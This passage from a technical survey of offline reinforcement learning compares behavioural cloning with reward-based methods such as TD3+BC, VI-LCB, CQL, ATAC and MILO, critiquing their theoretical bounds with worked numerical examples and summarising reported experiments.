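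For example, a learner might copy the data policy exactly in 99.9% of recorded states and be off by 1 in the rest. Then √ε₀ is about 0.03, but the maximum error is at least 1. With C·L_P = 1, R_max = 1, ε_β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the first part of the bound is about 13 as published and at least 110 with the maximum restored. The larger bound is vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In states outside the data, nothing limits the imitation error. The published step is valid only if the learner copies the data policy almost as well in every state as it does on average in the recorded ones, which amounts to assuming there is no distribution shift.

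The term T·δ_min depends on an assumption that the proof does not derive from the algorithm, namely that the adjustments to α keep every improvement above a positive constant for a long time. This cannot hold indefinitely, because the shortfall from the optimal policy cannot drop below zero. The supporting result, that an idealised update never makes the policy worse, uses the true Q function of the current policy, but the algorithm has only Q̂. The result therefore omits the critic's error, which is all that L contains.

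The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Tan and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters on 39 datasets covering locomotion, two kinds of maze and robot-hand manipulation.

| Rule for α | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Moved steadily from 2.5 to ASPC's final value | 66.7 |
| Fixed at ASPC's final value | 71.8 |
| Adjusted by ASPC | 77.9 |

All four rows use the same critic. A better fixed weight for each dataset accounts for about 15 of the 21 points gained, and adjusting the weight during training accounts for the other 6. By the end of training, the weight α had fallen to around 0.1, close to cloning, on narrow expert demonstrations of manipulation, and had risen above 10 in mazes with very poor demonstrations. This trend is consistent with the bound for imperfect demonstrations, which has its minimum at λ = 2b/L.

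Tan and colleagues also added a layer to the critic network and normalised the output of each layer, because adjusting α with TD3+BC's original critic often led to severe overestimation and collapse.

### Mixing policies instead of averaging actions

The penalty in TD3+BC produces a compromise between the recorded action and the highest-value action. An alternative is to mix whole policies, following the data policy π_β with probability m at each step and the learner π̂ otherwise. Which is better depends on the shape of the value function. In the example with value −a² and a recorded action of 2, averaging the recorded and best actions gives 1 and loses 1, while choosing between them with equal probability loses 2 on average. But if a parked car blocks the road and drivers pass it on either side, averaging their actions steers into the car, whereas a mixture passes on one side or the other.

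Kim and Oh build such a mixture into the critic. (They write λ for the weight m.) Their method computes the target for each recorded step from the target for the next one:

G_t = r_t + γ[(1 − m)·Q̂(s_{t+1},π̂(s_{t+1})) + m·G_{t+1}].

When m = 0, this is the ordinary target, which depends entirely on the critic's estimate for the learner's next action. A larger m gives more weight to the recorded rewards that followed. If the computation is exact, the critic converges to the Q function of the mixture mπ_β + (1−m)π̂. Kim and Oh add a penalty of strength c that lowers value estimates for actions rare in the data.

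Leaving out sampling error, they prove that the mixture's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most the sum of two terms:

- (2m·R_max/(1−γ)²) · 𝔼[TV(π*,π_β)]
- (2c(1−m)/(1−γ)) · 𝔼[TV(π*,π̂) · (ξ + γD/(1−γ))]

Both averages are over the states visited by a mixture of π_β and π*, and the total variation distances compare action probabilities within a state. The first term is the performance lost by following the data policy. It is zero if that policy is optimal or if m is 0. It contains the square of the effective horizon for the same reason that the discounted bound for cloning does.

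The second term is the performance lost by learning from deliberately lowered values. In it, ξ is the sum over actions of [π*(a|s) + π̂(a|s)]/π_β(a|s), and D is the average of π̂(a|s)/π_β(a|s) under π̂, minus 1. Both become very large if the learner favours an action that the data policy almost never takes, and D is zero if the two policies agree. D is multiplied by γ/(1−γ) because this disagreement also affects later states. The whole term is zero if the learner acts optimally.

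Suppose every state has two actions, and the data policy chooses the right one with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.95. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the first term is 2,000m and the second is about 5.4(1−m). Any mixing makes the bound worse, and at m = 0.5 it is about 1,000, although returns can differ by at most 200. If instead the data policy errs once in a thousand steps and the learner errs half the time, the second term exceeds 250,000 at m = 0, while the total at m = 1 is 20. In both cases the best choice is an extreme, either ordinary Q-learning (m = 0) or the data policy alone (m = 1), because the bound is linear in m once the learner and the state distribution are fixed. A value in between can only help by changing what the learner learns. Kim and Oh claim an advantage over m = 0 only under suitable conditions on the quality and coverage of the data.

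Another of their theorems is more directly relevant to the gap to an expert. If sampling error is again ignored, the mixture earns at least as much as the data policy, plus c(1−m)/(1−γ) times the average of D over the mixture's states, so the gap is at most zero if the recordings are the expert's. This guarantee is of little use for a deterministic expert, because D is infinite unless the learner copies the expert exactly. With limited data, π_β stands for the recorded action frequencies, so the gap between those frequencies and the real expert must be added. The penalty c must also outweigh a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of times each state-action pair appears, and with continuous states most pairs appear at most once.

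The algorithm trains only π̂ and has no model of π_β, so it never forms the mixture that the theorems describe. It still performed well in experiments, with a total score of 1,252 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 1,013 for TD3+BC and 1,010 for CQL, the source of Kim and Oh's penalty. On the three expert datasets it averaged 108, compared with 105 for TD3+BC and 102 for cloning.

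## Pessimistic value estimates on expert-like data

TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but does not correct the critic. A pessimistic method lets the policy choose any action, but it lowers an action's estimated value more when less data supports the estimate. Unlike cloning, both methods need rewards and a critic. For finite sets of states, whether using them gives a better guarantee than cloning the same data depends mainly on how often the data depart from the behaviour the learner is trying to match.

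### Why the highest average misleads

Suppose a learner faces a single decision with ten possible actions and has 1,000 recordings. The best action always earns 0.5 and appears in 900 of them. Every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these appears only once and earns 1, it has the highest average in the data. A learner that picks the highest average will then choose it, although it earns 0.25 less on average than the best action. More data does not rule this out. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of recordings from 500 upwards, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and choosing the highest average still loses almost 0.3.

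Their remedy is to rank actions by a *lower confidence bound*, the average reward minus a penalty of √(log(2|A|/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of times the action appears, |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.06 for the common action and 1.73 for the one that appears once. The actions then score 0.44 and −0.73 respectively, so the learner correctly chooses the common one.

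Cloning would also get this right by taking the most common action. With one state and C* below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, and the chance that another action outnumbers it falls exponentially with the number of recordings. That is faster than the rate guaranteed for the lower confidence bound. With many states, however, taking the most common action can fail no matter how much data there is. If C* is 1.2, the data can contain slightly more wrong actions than right ones in almost a fifth of the states. A method that uses the recorded rewards can still learn the right action there.

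### Value iteration with a lower confidence bound

When a task has many steps, an error in one state's estimated value also affects the estimates for the states that lead to it. Rashidinejad and colleagues handle this with VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), which works on finite sets of states and actions. N now counts recorded steps instead of episodes.

1. Divide the recorded steps at random into T + 1 batches, where T = log N/(1−γ). Set every value estimate V(s) to 0, and start with the policy that takes the most common action in the first batch.
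2. Take the next batch. For each state-action pair, count its appearances n, average its rewards to get r̂(s,a), and note how often each next state follows.
3. Compute Q̂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ · (the average of V over the observed next states). The penalty b(s,a) is √(L/n)/(1−γ), where L is a constant times a logarithm, and a pair that doesn't appear counts as n = 1.
4. In each state, find the action with the highest Q̂. If that Q̂ is above V(s), raise V(s) to match it and adopt the action. Otherwise, keep the old value and action.
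5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no batches remain.

Using a fresh batch each time keeps the new data independent of the current value estimates. This simplifies the proof, but Rashidinejad and colleagues say that practical versions don't need fresh batches.

The proof starts from the event that every penalty is at least as large as the estimation error it has to cover, which has probability at least 1 − δ. In that event, V(s) never exceeds the true value of the learner's policy. Let V̂ be the average of V over the starting states, and split the gap in two:

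J(π_E) − J(π̂) = [J(π_E) − V̂] + [V̂ − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero. It is the only part that depends on the states the learner will actually reach, so distribution shift cannot increase the bound. In the first bracket, V̂ is at least as high as the estimate for the expert's actions, because the learner takes the maximum over actions. Each step along the expert's path lowers that estimate by at most 2b relative to the truth. Apart from a remainder that shrinks with the number of rounds,

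J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · 𝔼[b(s,a)], with s from d_E and a from π_E.

Only the penalties on the expert's own actions therefore matter. A state-action pair that makes up a share μ(s,a) of the data appears about Nμ(s,a) times, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√(Nμ(s,a)). For a deterministic expert, the average of this quantity is at most √(SC*/N), where S is the number of states.

The constants in the proof are far too conservative for practical use. With 50 states, two actions, γ = 0.99, a million recorded steps and δ = 1/N, each batch contains about 720 steps and L is about 53,000. Every penalty then exceeds 800, although no return can exceed 100. Since no Q̂ rises above 0, the algorithm returns its initial policy, and so in effect clones the most common actions in less than 0.1% of the data.

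### From expert data to mixed data

The table gives Rashidinejad and colleagues' bounds on the shortfall from the best policy, without constants or logarithms. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

| Data | VI-LCB, upper bound | Any method, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Almost purely expert (C* − 1 of order 1/N) | S/((1−γ)⁴N) | S/((1−γ)²N) |
| Mixed | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

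Ten times as much data shrinks the first upper bound by a factor of ten, but the second only by a factor of about three. The user doesn't have to specify which kind of data the learner has.

For one-step decisions with S ≥ 2 states and N recordings, the upper and lower bounds agree across the whole range of C*, at √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N. With 50 states and a million recordings, this is 0.00005 at C* = 1, about 0.0004 at C* = 1.002 and about 0.007 at C* = 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB has a similarly smooth transition over many steps, but they prove it only for a variant on a small three-step example. The many-step case is harder because an action's score also depends on estimated values at later steps, so a large number of recordings does not ensure that the right action scores highest.

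Later work removed the extra factors of the effective horizon. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of VI-LCB with a *Bernstein penalty*, which is smaller when the value of the next state varies little. This version needs on the order of SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) recorded steps to come within ε of the best return, and that matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The original analysis has (1−γ)⁵ in place of (1−γ)³. With 50 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the requirement falls from 10¹² steps to 10⁸, ignoring constants.

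*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the equivalent result for a fixed horizon. This result holds for any target accuracy, whereas earlier guarantees applied only once the data exceeded about H⁶SC* or H⁹SC* samples. However, the improved bounds contain C* instead of C* − 1, so they do not by themselves give the faster 1/N rate on almost purely expert data.

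### Cloning and pessimism on the same recordings

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches directly. They take the expert to be the best possible policy and assume that the discounted total reward of any episode is at most 1, as when a robot either succeeds at its task or fails. H is the effective horizon and N is again the number of recorded steps. Up to constants and logarithms, they prove three bounds:

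- Cloning falls short of the expert by at most (C*−1)H/2 + SH/N.
- Pessimistic value iteration falls short by at most √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N.
- If C* = 1, every offline method falls short by at least SH/N on some problem.

The proof for cloning adds two losses: the shortfall of the policy that generated the data, and the loss from copying that policy imperfectly. For the first, the definition of C* implies that the data policy departs from the expert with an average probability of at most C* − 1 in the states the expert visits. This gives at most (C* − 1)H expected departures over the effective horizon, each of which lowers the return by at most 1. The resulting bound is twice the published first term. The published proof doesn't justify its factor of ½, but the comparison ignores constants. The second loss is given by Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular bound with one factor of H removed, because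 an episode can now lose at most 1.

Kumar and colleagues analyse VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty. The gap between the expert's value and the learned policy's is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the expert's path, plus two other terms. The chance that the penalties fail to cover the errors adds about 1/N, and expert actions missing from the data add at most the order of C*SH/N. If each penalty reflected the full range of possible returns, the sum of the penalties would be of order H√(C*S/N). A Bernstein penalty instead reflects the standard deviation of the next state's value. Because the total reward is at most 1, the variances along an episode add up to a constant rather than growing with H. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then reduces the sum of the penalties to order √(C*SH/N).

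The proof of the lower bound reuses Rajaraman and colleagues' example, in which the learner has to guess how to act in states missing from the data. The learner reaches such a state in a fraction of episodes of order SH/N, and it receives no further reward after a wrong guess. As before, recorded rewards don't help in these states.

The next table gives the two upper bounds for S = 50 and H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. A C* of 1.002 corresponds roughly to one wrong action in every 500 recorded steps.

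| Data | Cloning | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| C* = 1, a million steps | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| C* = 1.002, a million steps | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| C* = 1.002, a hundred million steps | 0.100 | 0.007 |

More data improves the bound for pessimism but hardly changes the bound for cloning, because cloning reproduces the wrong actions in the data however much data it has. The cloning bound becomes larger than the pessimism bound once C* − 1 exceeds about 2√(S/(HN)), which is 0.0014 for a million steps.

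Both figures are only upper bounds, so they do not rank the algorithms. The cloning bound assumes that every wrong action forfeits the whole reward, which is often untrue of the data. If the recorded episodes earn 0.99 on average, the data policy is at most 0.01 below the maximum of 1. Replacing the first term with 0.01 lowers the cloning bound to 0.015, well below the pessimism bound. The figure of 0.076 for pessimism on perfect data may also be an artefact of the proof, because Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain a 1/N rate for such data. The omitted logarithms also affect the comparison, because a factor of log N, about 14 here, would multiply SH/N by 14 but the square-root term by only 3.7.

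The choice of comparison policy also matters. If the expert itself took the wrong actions, cloning's gap to that expert is only of order SH/N, and the first term measures a missed chance to do better than the expert. C* can exceed 1 even when every recorded action is right, for example if the robot starts from different positions when deployed than in the recordings.

### States where the choice of action matters

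In many tasks, only a few decisions require precision. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways, but it must close its gripper precisely. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if it has a large set of good actions, each with a value within ε/H of the best action's, and all other actions are clearly worse. The states in a wide corridor are non-critical, but a narrow doorway is critical, as is every state on a path along a cliff edge.

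Rewards should help in non-critical states because a learner only has to identify one of many good actions, whereas cloning also reproduces the occasional bad one. Kumar and colleagues formalise this for policies that spend at most 1/H of their time in critical states, or about one step per effective horizon. They conclude that a suitable pessimistic method then does at least as well as cloning, up to constants. In a non-critical state, their bound on the chance of a bad action falls exponentially with the number of times the state appears in the data, while the bound for cloning falls as 1/N. For critical states, they reuse the general bound for pessimism, with SH replaced by S.

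This result is more useful as an explanation than as a theorem because its assumptions conflict. It requires C* to be at most 1 + 1/N, which allows about one wrong action in the entire dataset if the expert is deterministic. But it also requires every action to appear in every state, so a dataset with 50 states and two actions must contain at least 50 wrong actions.

Pessimism also has the larger bound when the dataset is large. In the running example with a million steps, its bound for critical states alone is √(S/N), or 0.007, which exceeds cloning's total bound of 0.005 on perfect data. Pessimism's bound can be smaller only if N is below about SH², which is 500,000 here.

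### Learning from failed attempts

Because noisy recordings include mistakes and their consequences, Kumar and colleagues ask whether pessimism on noisy data can beat cloning on an equal amount of expert data. They assume that for some threshold b, every state-action pair that takes up at least b/H of the expert's time makes up at least b of the data. With H = 100 and b = 0.01, a pair that the expert visits in one step out of 10,000 must make up 1% of the recordings. The shortfall is then at most of order

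√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*S/N.

Kumar and colleagues set b = √H/N and conclude that the bound grows like √H, compared with H for cloning. But at that value of b, the second term alone equals √H. This exceeds the maximum total reward of 1, so the bound is vacuous. With b = 0.01 and the earlier values, the bound is 0.21, still far above the 0.005 for cloning expert data. The proof also produces a term Sb, equal to 0.5 here, that the stated result omits. The theory therefore does not establish an advantage for noisy data at these sizes, and the support for one comes from experiments.

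Two simpler methods also use rewards. *Filtered cloning* copies only the highest-scoring episodes, which can lower C* but leaves less data. Keeping a tenth of the episodes raises SH/N from 0.005 to 0.05. The other method estimates the value of the data policy and improves on that policy once. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can fall short when success requires joining parts of several failed episodes. The data policy may rarely complete the task from any state, so its values give little information about what a better policy could do next, and the learner needs several rounds of improvement.

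### Experiments on grids, robots, mazes and games

Kumar and colleagues first tested these ideas on 10 × 10 grids where the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing after stepping into lava. In one step out of ten, the agent moved in a direction it had not chosen. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the usual starting point. When the data started elsewhere or included random behaviour, the offline reinforcement learning methods did much better.

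The experiments on larger tasks used conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL adds the average of log Σ_a exp Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a_data) to the critic's loss, where a_data is the recorded action. This term lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of recorded actions. CQL's pessimism comes from this term instead of from counts, and the theorems above do not cover CQL with neural networks.

In the robot tasks, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object, in two cases after clearing an obstruction. Each training set had 5,000 episodes. In the maze tasks, a simulated four-legged ant had to reach a target. The table gives success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the average published score on seven Atari games.

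| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, no obstruction | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Drawer behind another drawer | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Drawer behind an object | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze, one start | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
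| Large maze, one start | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Atari | 75.8 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 109.3 |

In the robot tasks, the noisy script opened or closed drawers successfully only about 40–50% of the time, but CQL trained on its attempts succeeded in more than 85% of trials. Cloning, trained only on successful episodes, succeeded in at most 33%. CQL's lead was larger on the 80-step task than on the 40-step one, as expected if the horizon matters, but the longer task was also harder in other ways.

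Half of the noisy Atari data came from a trained agent and half from the same agent early in its training. CQL trained on these data beat behavioural cloning trained on expert data in five of the seven games and lost in Pong and Q*bert. The method with a single improvement step averaged only 55 on the same noisy data.

On expert data, CQL's advantage over cloning depended heavily on tuning. Kumar and colleagues also tested four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, bringing the total besides Atari to 11 tasks. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the 11, while tuned CQL did better on eight. The tuning used no new episodes. The researchers randomly switched off 40% of the critic's units during training if its values became extremely negative, and if the values were stable they added a regulariser meant to increase the network's effective capacity.

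The cloning scores had an advantage too, because they came from the best version found during training, and finding that version requires test runs. With only three random seeds, small differences such as 55.9 against 53.2 are within the variation between runs.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*From Imitation to Optimization* found that rewards can add a lot even when the data are close to expert data, as human driving data are. On 1,000 unseen traffic scenarios, CQL had 3.2 times the success rate of the best cloned policy and 7.4 times fewer collisions, using the same recordings and the same kind of network. Not all of the difference can be credited to pessimism, because CQL also learned from a reward that the cloned policy had no access to. The researcher designed this reward to favour progress along the route and penalise discomfort and short times to collision, so it distinguishes safe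 driving from near misses even if nobody in the data crashes.

Results on robots fit the theory better. *MAC-v2* (2026) describes cloning as a strong baseline that is hard to improve on with offline reinforcement learning when most demonstrations are successful or close to expert. *AWLS* (2026) varied the quality of the data by adding noise to an expert that almost always succeeded, until it succeeded less than 20% of the time, and mixing the resulting episodes with clean ones. Every method got worse as the noisy share grew, but one that gave more weight to actions with a high estimated advantage kept a higher success rate than either cloning or direct maximisation of Q̂. In one task, the cloned policy's movements resembled both the clean and the noisy demonstrations, while those of the weighted method stayed close to the clean ones.

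Some of the apparent benefit of rewards may come from comparing against a weak form of cloning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average D4RL scores for cloned policies that can represent several distinct actions in the same state. On medium-quality Hopper data, an ordinary cloned policy scored 52.9 and TD3+BC, which uses rewards, scored 59.3. Without rewards, cloning with a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, scored 65.3, and cloning with a consistency model, a faster relative, scored 71.7.

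More data also does not always help. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained cloned policies for simulated robot tasks on datasets of different sizes drawn from the same source. On one task, 50,000 episodes gave slightly worse performance than 10,000, and on another, 30,000 did worse than 10,000. The differences were statistically significant and persisted with networks four times as large. One possible explanation is that an overfitted policy stays closer to individual recorded movements and so drifts less, but Park and Levine leave this open. These results are consistent with a bound that shrinks with N, since performance can get worse while staying within the bound, but they make the bounds a poor guide to how much a particular robot will gain from more recordings.

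### Judging the data before training

C* would be the natural measure for choosing a method, but it depends on how often the best policy visits each state, which the learner doesn't know. In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) propose a score that needs only the data. They train a critic for the data policy, draw random actions in the recorded states, and match these with the recorded actions. They assign each match the estimated value of the random action minus the squared distance between the two actions. They call the resulting score the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, and a higher score is supposed to indicate better data. Computing it takes about ten minutes on an old consumer graphics card.

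Across D4RL datasets, the score correlated more strongly with the average performance of seven algorithms than the alternatives tested did. For HalfCheetah, the score rises from almost 0 on random data to 469 on medium data and 1,186 on expert data. On the 15 standard datasets, however, it ranks the data for each robot in the same order as the average recorded reward, which is trivial to compute. Both rank Hopper's medium data above its medium-replay data, although the algorithms averaged 62 on the medium data and 76 on the medium-replay data.

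The seven algorithms also include cloning, so the test shows whether the score predicts average performance, not whether offline reinforcement learning will beat cloning on a given dataset. Training both is the direct way to find out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method cannot beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for a reliable improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

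## Training against the worst case that the data allow

VI-LCB counts how often each state-action pair appears, which doesn't help when almost every state is new. A learner can avoid counting by starting from a set of candidate value functions and training against the least favourable one that roughly fits the data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game called ATAC. The critic searches for a value function under which the learner looks bad compared with the policy that produced the data. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism*.

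### The two-player game

Let μ be the policy that produced the data, and let 𝔼 be an average over the recordings. 𝓕 is the set of candidate value functions, and f(s,π) is the average of f(s,a) over the actions that π might take in s. The game uses two quantities:

- 𝓛(π,f) = 𝔼[f(s,π) − f(s,a)] is the learner's estimated advantage over the recorded actions.
- 𝓔(π,f) = 𝔼[(f(s,a) − r(s,a) − γf(s′,π))²], with f(s′,π) averaged over the possible next states, measures how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions. It is zero when f is Q^π, the learner's true value function.

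For each policy π, the critic picks the function f_π in 𝓕 that minimises 𝓛(π,f) + β𝓔(π,f). The learner picks the policy π̂ that maximises 𝓛(π,f_π). The weight β ≥ 0 sets how closely the critic must fit the data.

Suppose drivers make a single choice between two routes. They take the usual route 80% of the time and it earns 0.5, while the rarer route earned 0.7 on average in the recordings. In the solution to the game, the learner takes the rarer route with probability 0.2 + 0.032β, as long as it takes both routes some of the time. The table also shows what happens if the rarer route really earns 0.3, despite its recorded average.

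| β | Chance of the rarer route | Reward if that route earns 0.7 | Reward if it earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The first row also shows what the drivers earn. If the recordings are accurate, the learner does at least as well as the drivers for every value of β. If the recordings are inaccurate, its loss relative to the drivers grows in proportion to β until it always takes the rarer route.

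### Why the learner is never worse than the data policy

Cheng and colleagues prove the first of these properties in general. They assume that 𝓕 contains Q^π for every policy π in the learner's set Π, and that Π contains μ. In the case of unlimited data, the proof has four steps.

1. By the performance difference lemma, applied on the states of the data, (1−γ)[J(π) − J(μ)] = 𝓛(π,Q^π).
2. Q^π fits the data perfectly, so 𝓛(π,Q^π) = 𝓛(π,Q^π) + β𝓔(π,Q^π).
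3. The critic could have chosen Q^π but chose f_π, so this sum is at least 𝓛(π,f_π) + β𝓔(π,f_π), which is at least 𝓛(π,f_π) because 𝓔 is never negative. The learner's score is therefore a lower bound on its true improvement over μ.
4. If the learner copies μ, then 𝓛(μ,f) = 0 for every f, because the two policies' actions have the same average value. The best available score is therefore at least 0, and J(π̂) ≥ J(μ).

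If the expert produced all the data, J(μ) equals J(π_E), so the learner's return is guaranteed to be at least as high as the expert's. The guarantee is weaker with mixed data. For example, if the expert's return is 80 and the recorded returns average 55, the learner could satisfy the theorem and still score 25 below the expert.

At β = 0 the critic does not use the rewards or transitions. If 𝓕 contains every function with values between 0 and V_max, the critic can make 𝓛 as low as −V_max times the average total variation distance between the learner's action probabilities and μ's. The learner does best by copying μ exactly, so the game becomes pure imitation. If 𝓕 contains only functions that change gradually with the action, the total variation distance is replaced by a Wasserstein distance, which treats nearby steering angles as similar.

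Earlier methods used *absolute pessimism*, in which the critic minimises the learner's estimated return itself. At β = 0, the critic assigns the lowest possible value to every policy, so its estimates give no basis for choosing between them. Safe improvement therefore depends on choosing β well.

### Rates with limited data

Let N be the number of recorded steps, which the theory treats as independent draws, and let ℓ = log(|𝓕||Π|/δ). V_max is the largest possible return, R_max/(1−γ). Apart from constants and an optimisation error, Cheng and colleagues show that

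J(μ) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max√(ℓ/N)/(1−γ) + βV_max²ℓ/((1−γ)N).

This goes to zero as long as β grows more slowly than N, and it shrinks like 1/√N if β grows no faster than √N. For a million policies and a million value functions, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and a million recorded steps, the first term is about 55 out of a possible 100. The second term is about 31β, which is larger than the first once β exceeds 1.8. With a hundred million steps, the first term falls to 5.5 and that threshold rises to 18.

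The first term is quadratic in the effective horizon, since V_max and the division by 1−γ each contribute a factor. For a deterministic expert, the log-loss bound for cloning is linear in the horizon and shrinks faster with more data, so the theory gives no reason to prefer ATAC on purely expert data.

ATAC's advantage comes from mixed data, where it can also compete with any policy in Π that the data cover. This second guarantee needs a further assumption, called *completeness*: for every f in 𝓕 and π in Π, the function r(s,a) + γ𝔼[f(s′,π)] must also be in 𝓕. With β of the order of N^(2/3), the shortfall from a covered policy is then at most of order

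V_max√C·ℓ^(1/3)/((1−γ)N^(1/3)).

Here C is the largest possible ratio of a candidate's squared inconsistency on the covered policy's path to its squared inconsistency on the data. C is never larger than the coverage coefficient C*, and it can be much smaller if the candidates generalise well. A thousand times as much data shrinks this bound only tenfold. Cheng and colleagues could get a 1/√N rate by imposing a hard limit on 𝓔 instead of a penalty, but that version is difficult to implement.

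Safe improvement requires neither completeness nor an accurate critic. When Cheng and colleagues compare the learner with some policy π, the error includes the critic's average inconsistency on the data minus its average inconsistency on the states and actions that π visits. If π is μ, the policy that collected the data, the two averages are equal and cancel.

### ATAC on the D4RL datasets

The theoretical algorithm alternates between finding the critic's best reply and shifting the policy slightly towards actions with high estimated value. It then returns a random mixture of all the policies it produced. The neural-network version keeps only the last policy and approximates the critic's best reply by giving the critic a learning rate a thousand times higher than the policy's. Cheng and colleagues also had to change the critic's loss because the usual one diverged on Hopper medium-replay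 data.

The table averages their scores over groups of D4RL datasets. "Absolute pessimism" is the same program with the other kind of critic. The CQL and cloning scores come from earlier papers.

| Datasets | Data policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion sets | 46.1 | 88.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 31.9 |
| Four expert robot-hand sets | 101.0 | 115.5 | 79.9 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
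| Eight robot-hand sets based on human demonstrations | 63.1 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The first two rows agree with the theory, although ATAC scored one or two points below the data policy on two of the four expert sets. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the data policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of values.

In the last row, ATAC performs far worse than the data policy however well β is tuned, and so does every other method tested. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Π does not contain μ, because people's actions can depend on more than the current state. That explanation is incomplete, because if the recorded state is Markov, some policy that depends only on the state visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the people did. Either the network cannot represent that policy, the recorded state omits something people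 were responding to, or there are too few recordings.

Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator, so these scores are not purely offline. They suggest that practitioners do the same, starting from β = 0 and raising it until performance drops. This is reasonably safe where the theorem's assumptions hold, but the last row of the table shows that even the first policy deployed could perform much worse than the people it copies.

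### Matching the expert inside a learned model

ATAC needs recorded rewards to do more than imitate. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner without recorded rewards. The learner has a small set of n_E state-action pairs from the expert and a large set of n transitions from other policies, which may be much worse than the expert. Each transition records a state, an action and the next state. The paper's method, MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data), has three steps.

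1. Fit a model P̂ of the transition probabilities to the large dataset.
2. For each state-action pair, compute an upper bound ω(s,a) on the model's error, meaning the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state. This sum is never more than 2. Set a penalty b(s,a) = H·min(ω(s,a), 2), which is high where the data are thin.
3. Choose the policy π that minimises, against the worst reward function f in a set 𝓡, the expert's average f in the recordings minus π's average of f − b in the model.

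The model lets the learner predict where its own actions lead, which an offline learner normally cannot do. The toy expert's recordings contain nothing about the verge, but other drivers' recordings show that turning leads back to the lane and holding does not. If the learner cannot eliminate its one-in-ten chance of turning out of the lane, it spends on average 9.7% of a three-step episode on the verge if it holds there, but only 6.3% if it turns back. Turning back brings its states closer to the expert's, so it learns to recover without an example from the expert.

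### Why the data need cover only the expert's path

Chang and colleagues assume that 𝓡 contains the true reward, that Π contains the expert and that ω is a valid bound on the model's error. With high probability,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8H²·𝔼[min(ω(s,a), 1)] + 2H√(log(2|𝓡|/δ)/(2n_E)),

where the average is over the expert's states and actions. Their paper counts costs, but in rewards Chang and colleagues' proof goes as follows.

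1. In the penalised model, no policy's return exceeds its true return. A modelling error of ω can inflate the estimated value of the next state by at most Hω, and the penalty subtracts that much. Backward induction extends this from the last step to the whole episode.
2. The gap is therefore at most J(π_E) minus the learner's return in the penalised model. Because the true reward is one of the adversary's options, this difference is at most H times the learner's score in the game, plus a sampling error for the expert's average.
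3. The learner has the lowest score of any policy in Π, so the expert's own score is at least as high.
4. The expert's score reflects only a second sampling error and the amount by which the penalised model undervalues the expert. That amount depends on ω along the expert's path and gives the first term of the bound.

The model's predictions elsewhere do not matter, because the penalty prevents the learner from gaining by going there. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, analyse a similar game without the penalty, and their bound requires the data to cover every policy in Π. If no recording shows what happens when a car holds its wheel straight on the verge, their coverage coefficient can be infinite even though the expert never goes there.

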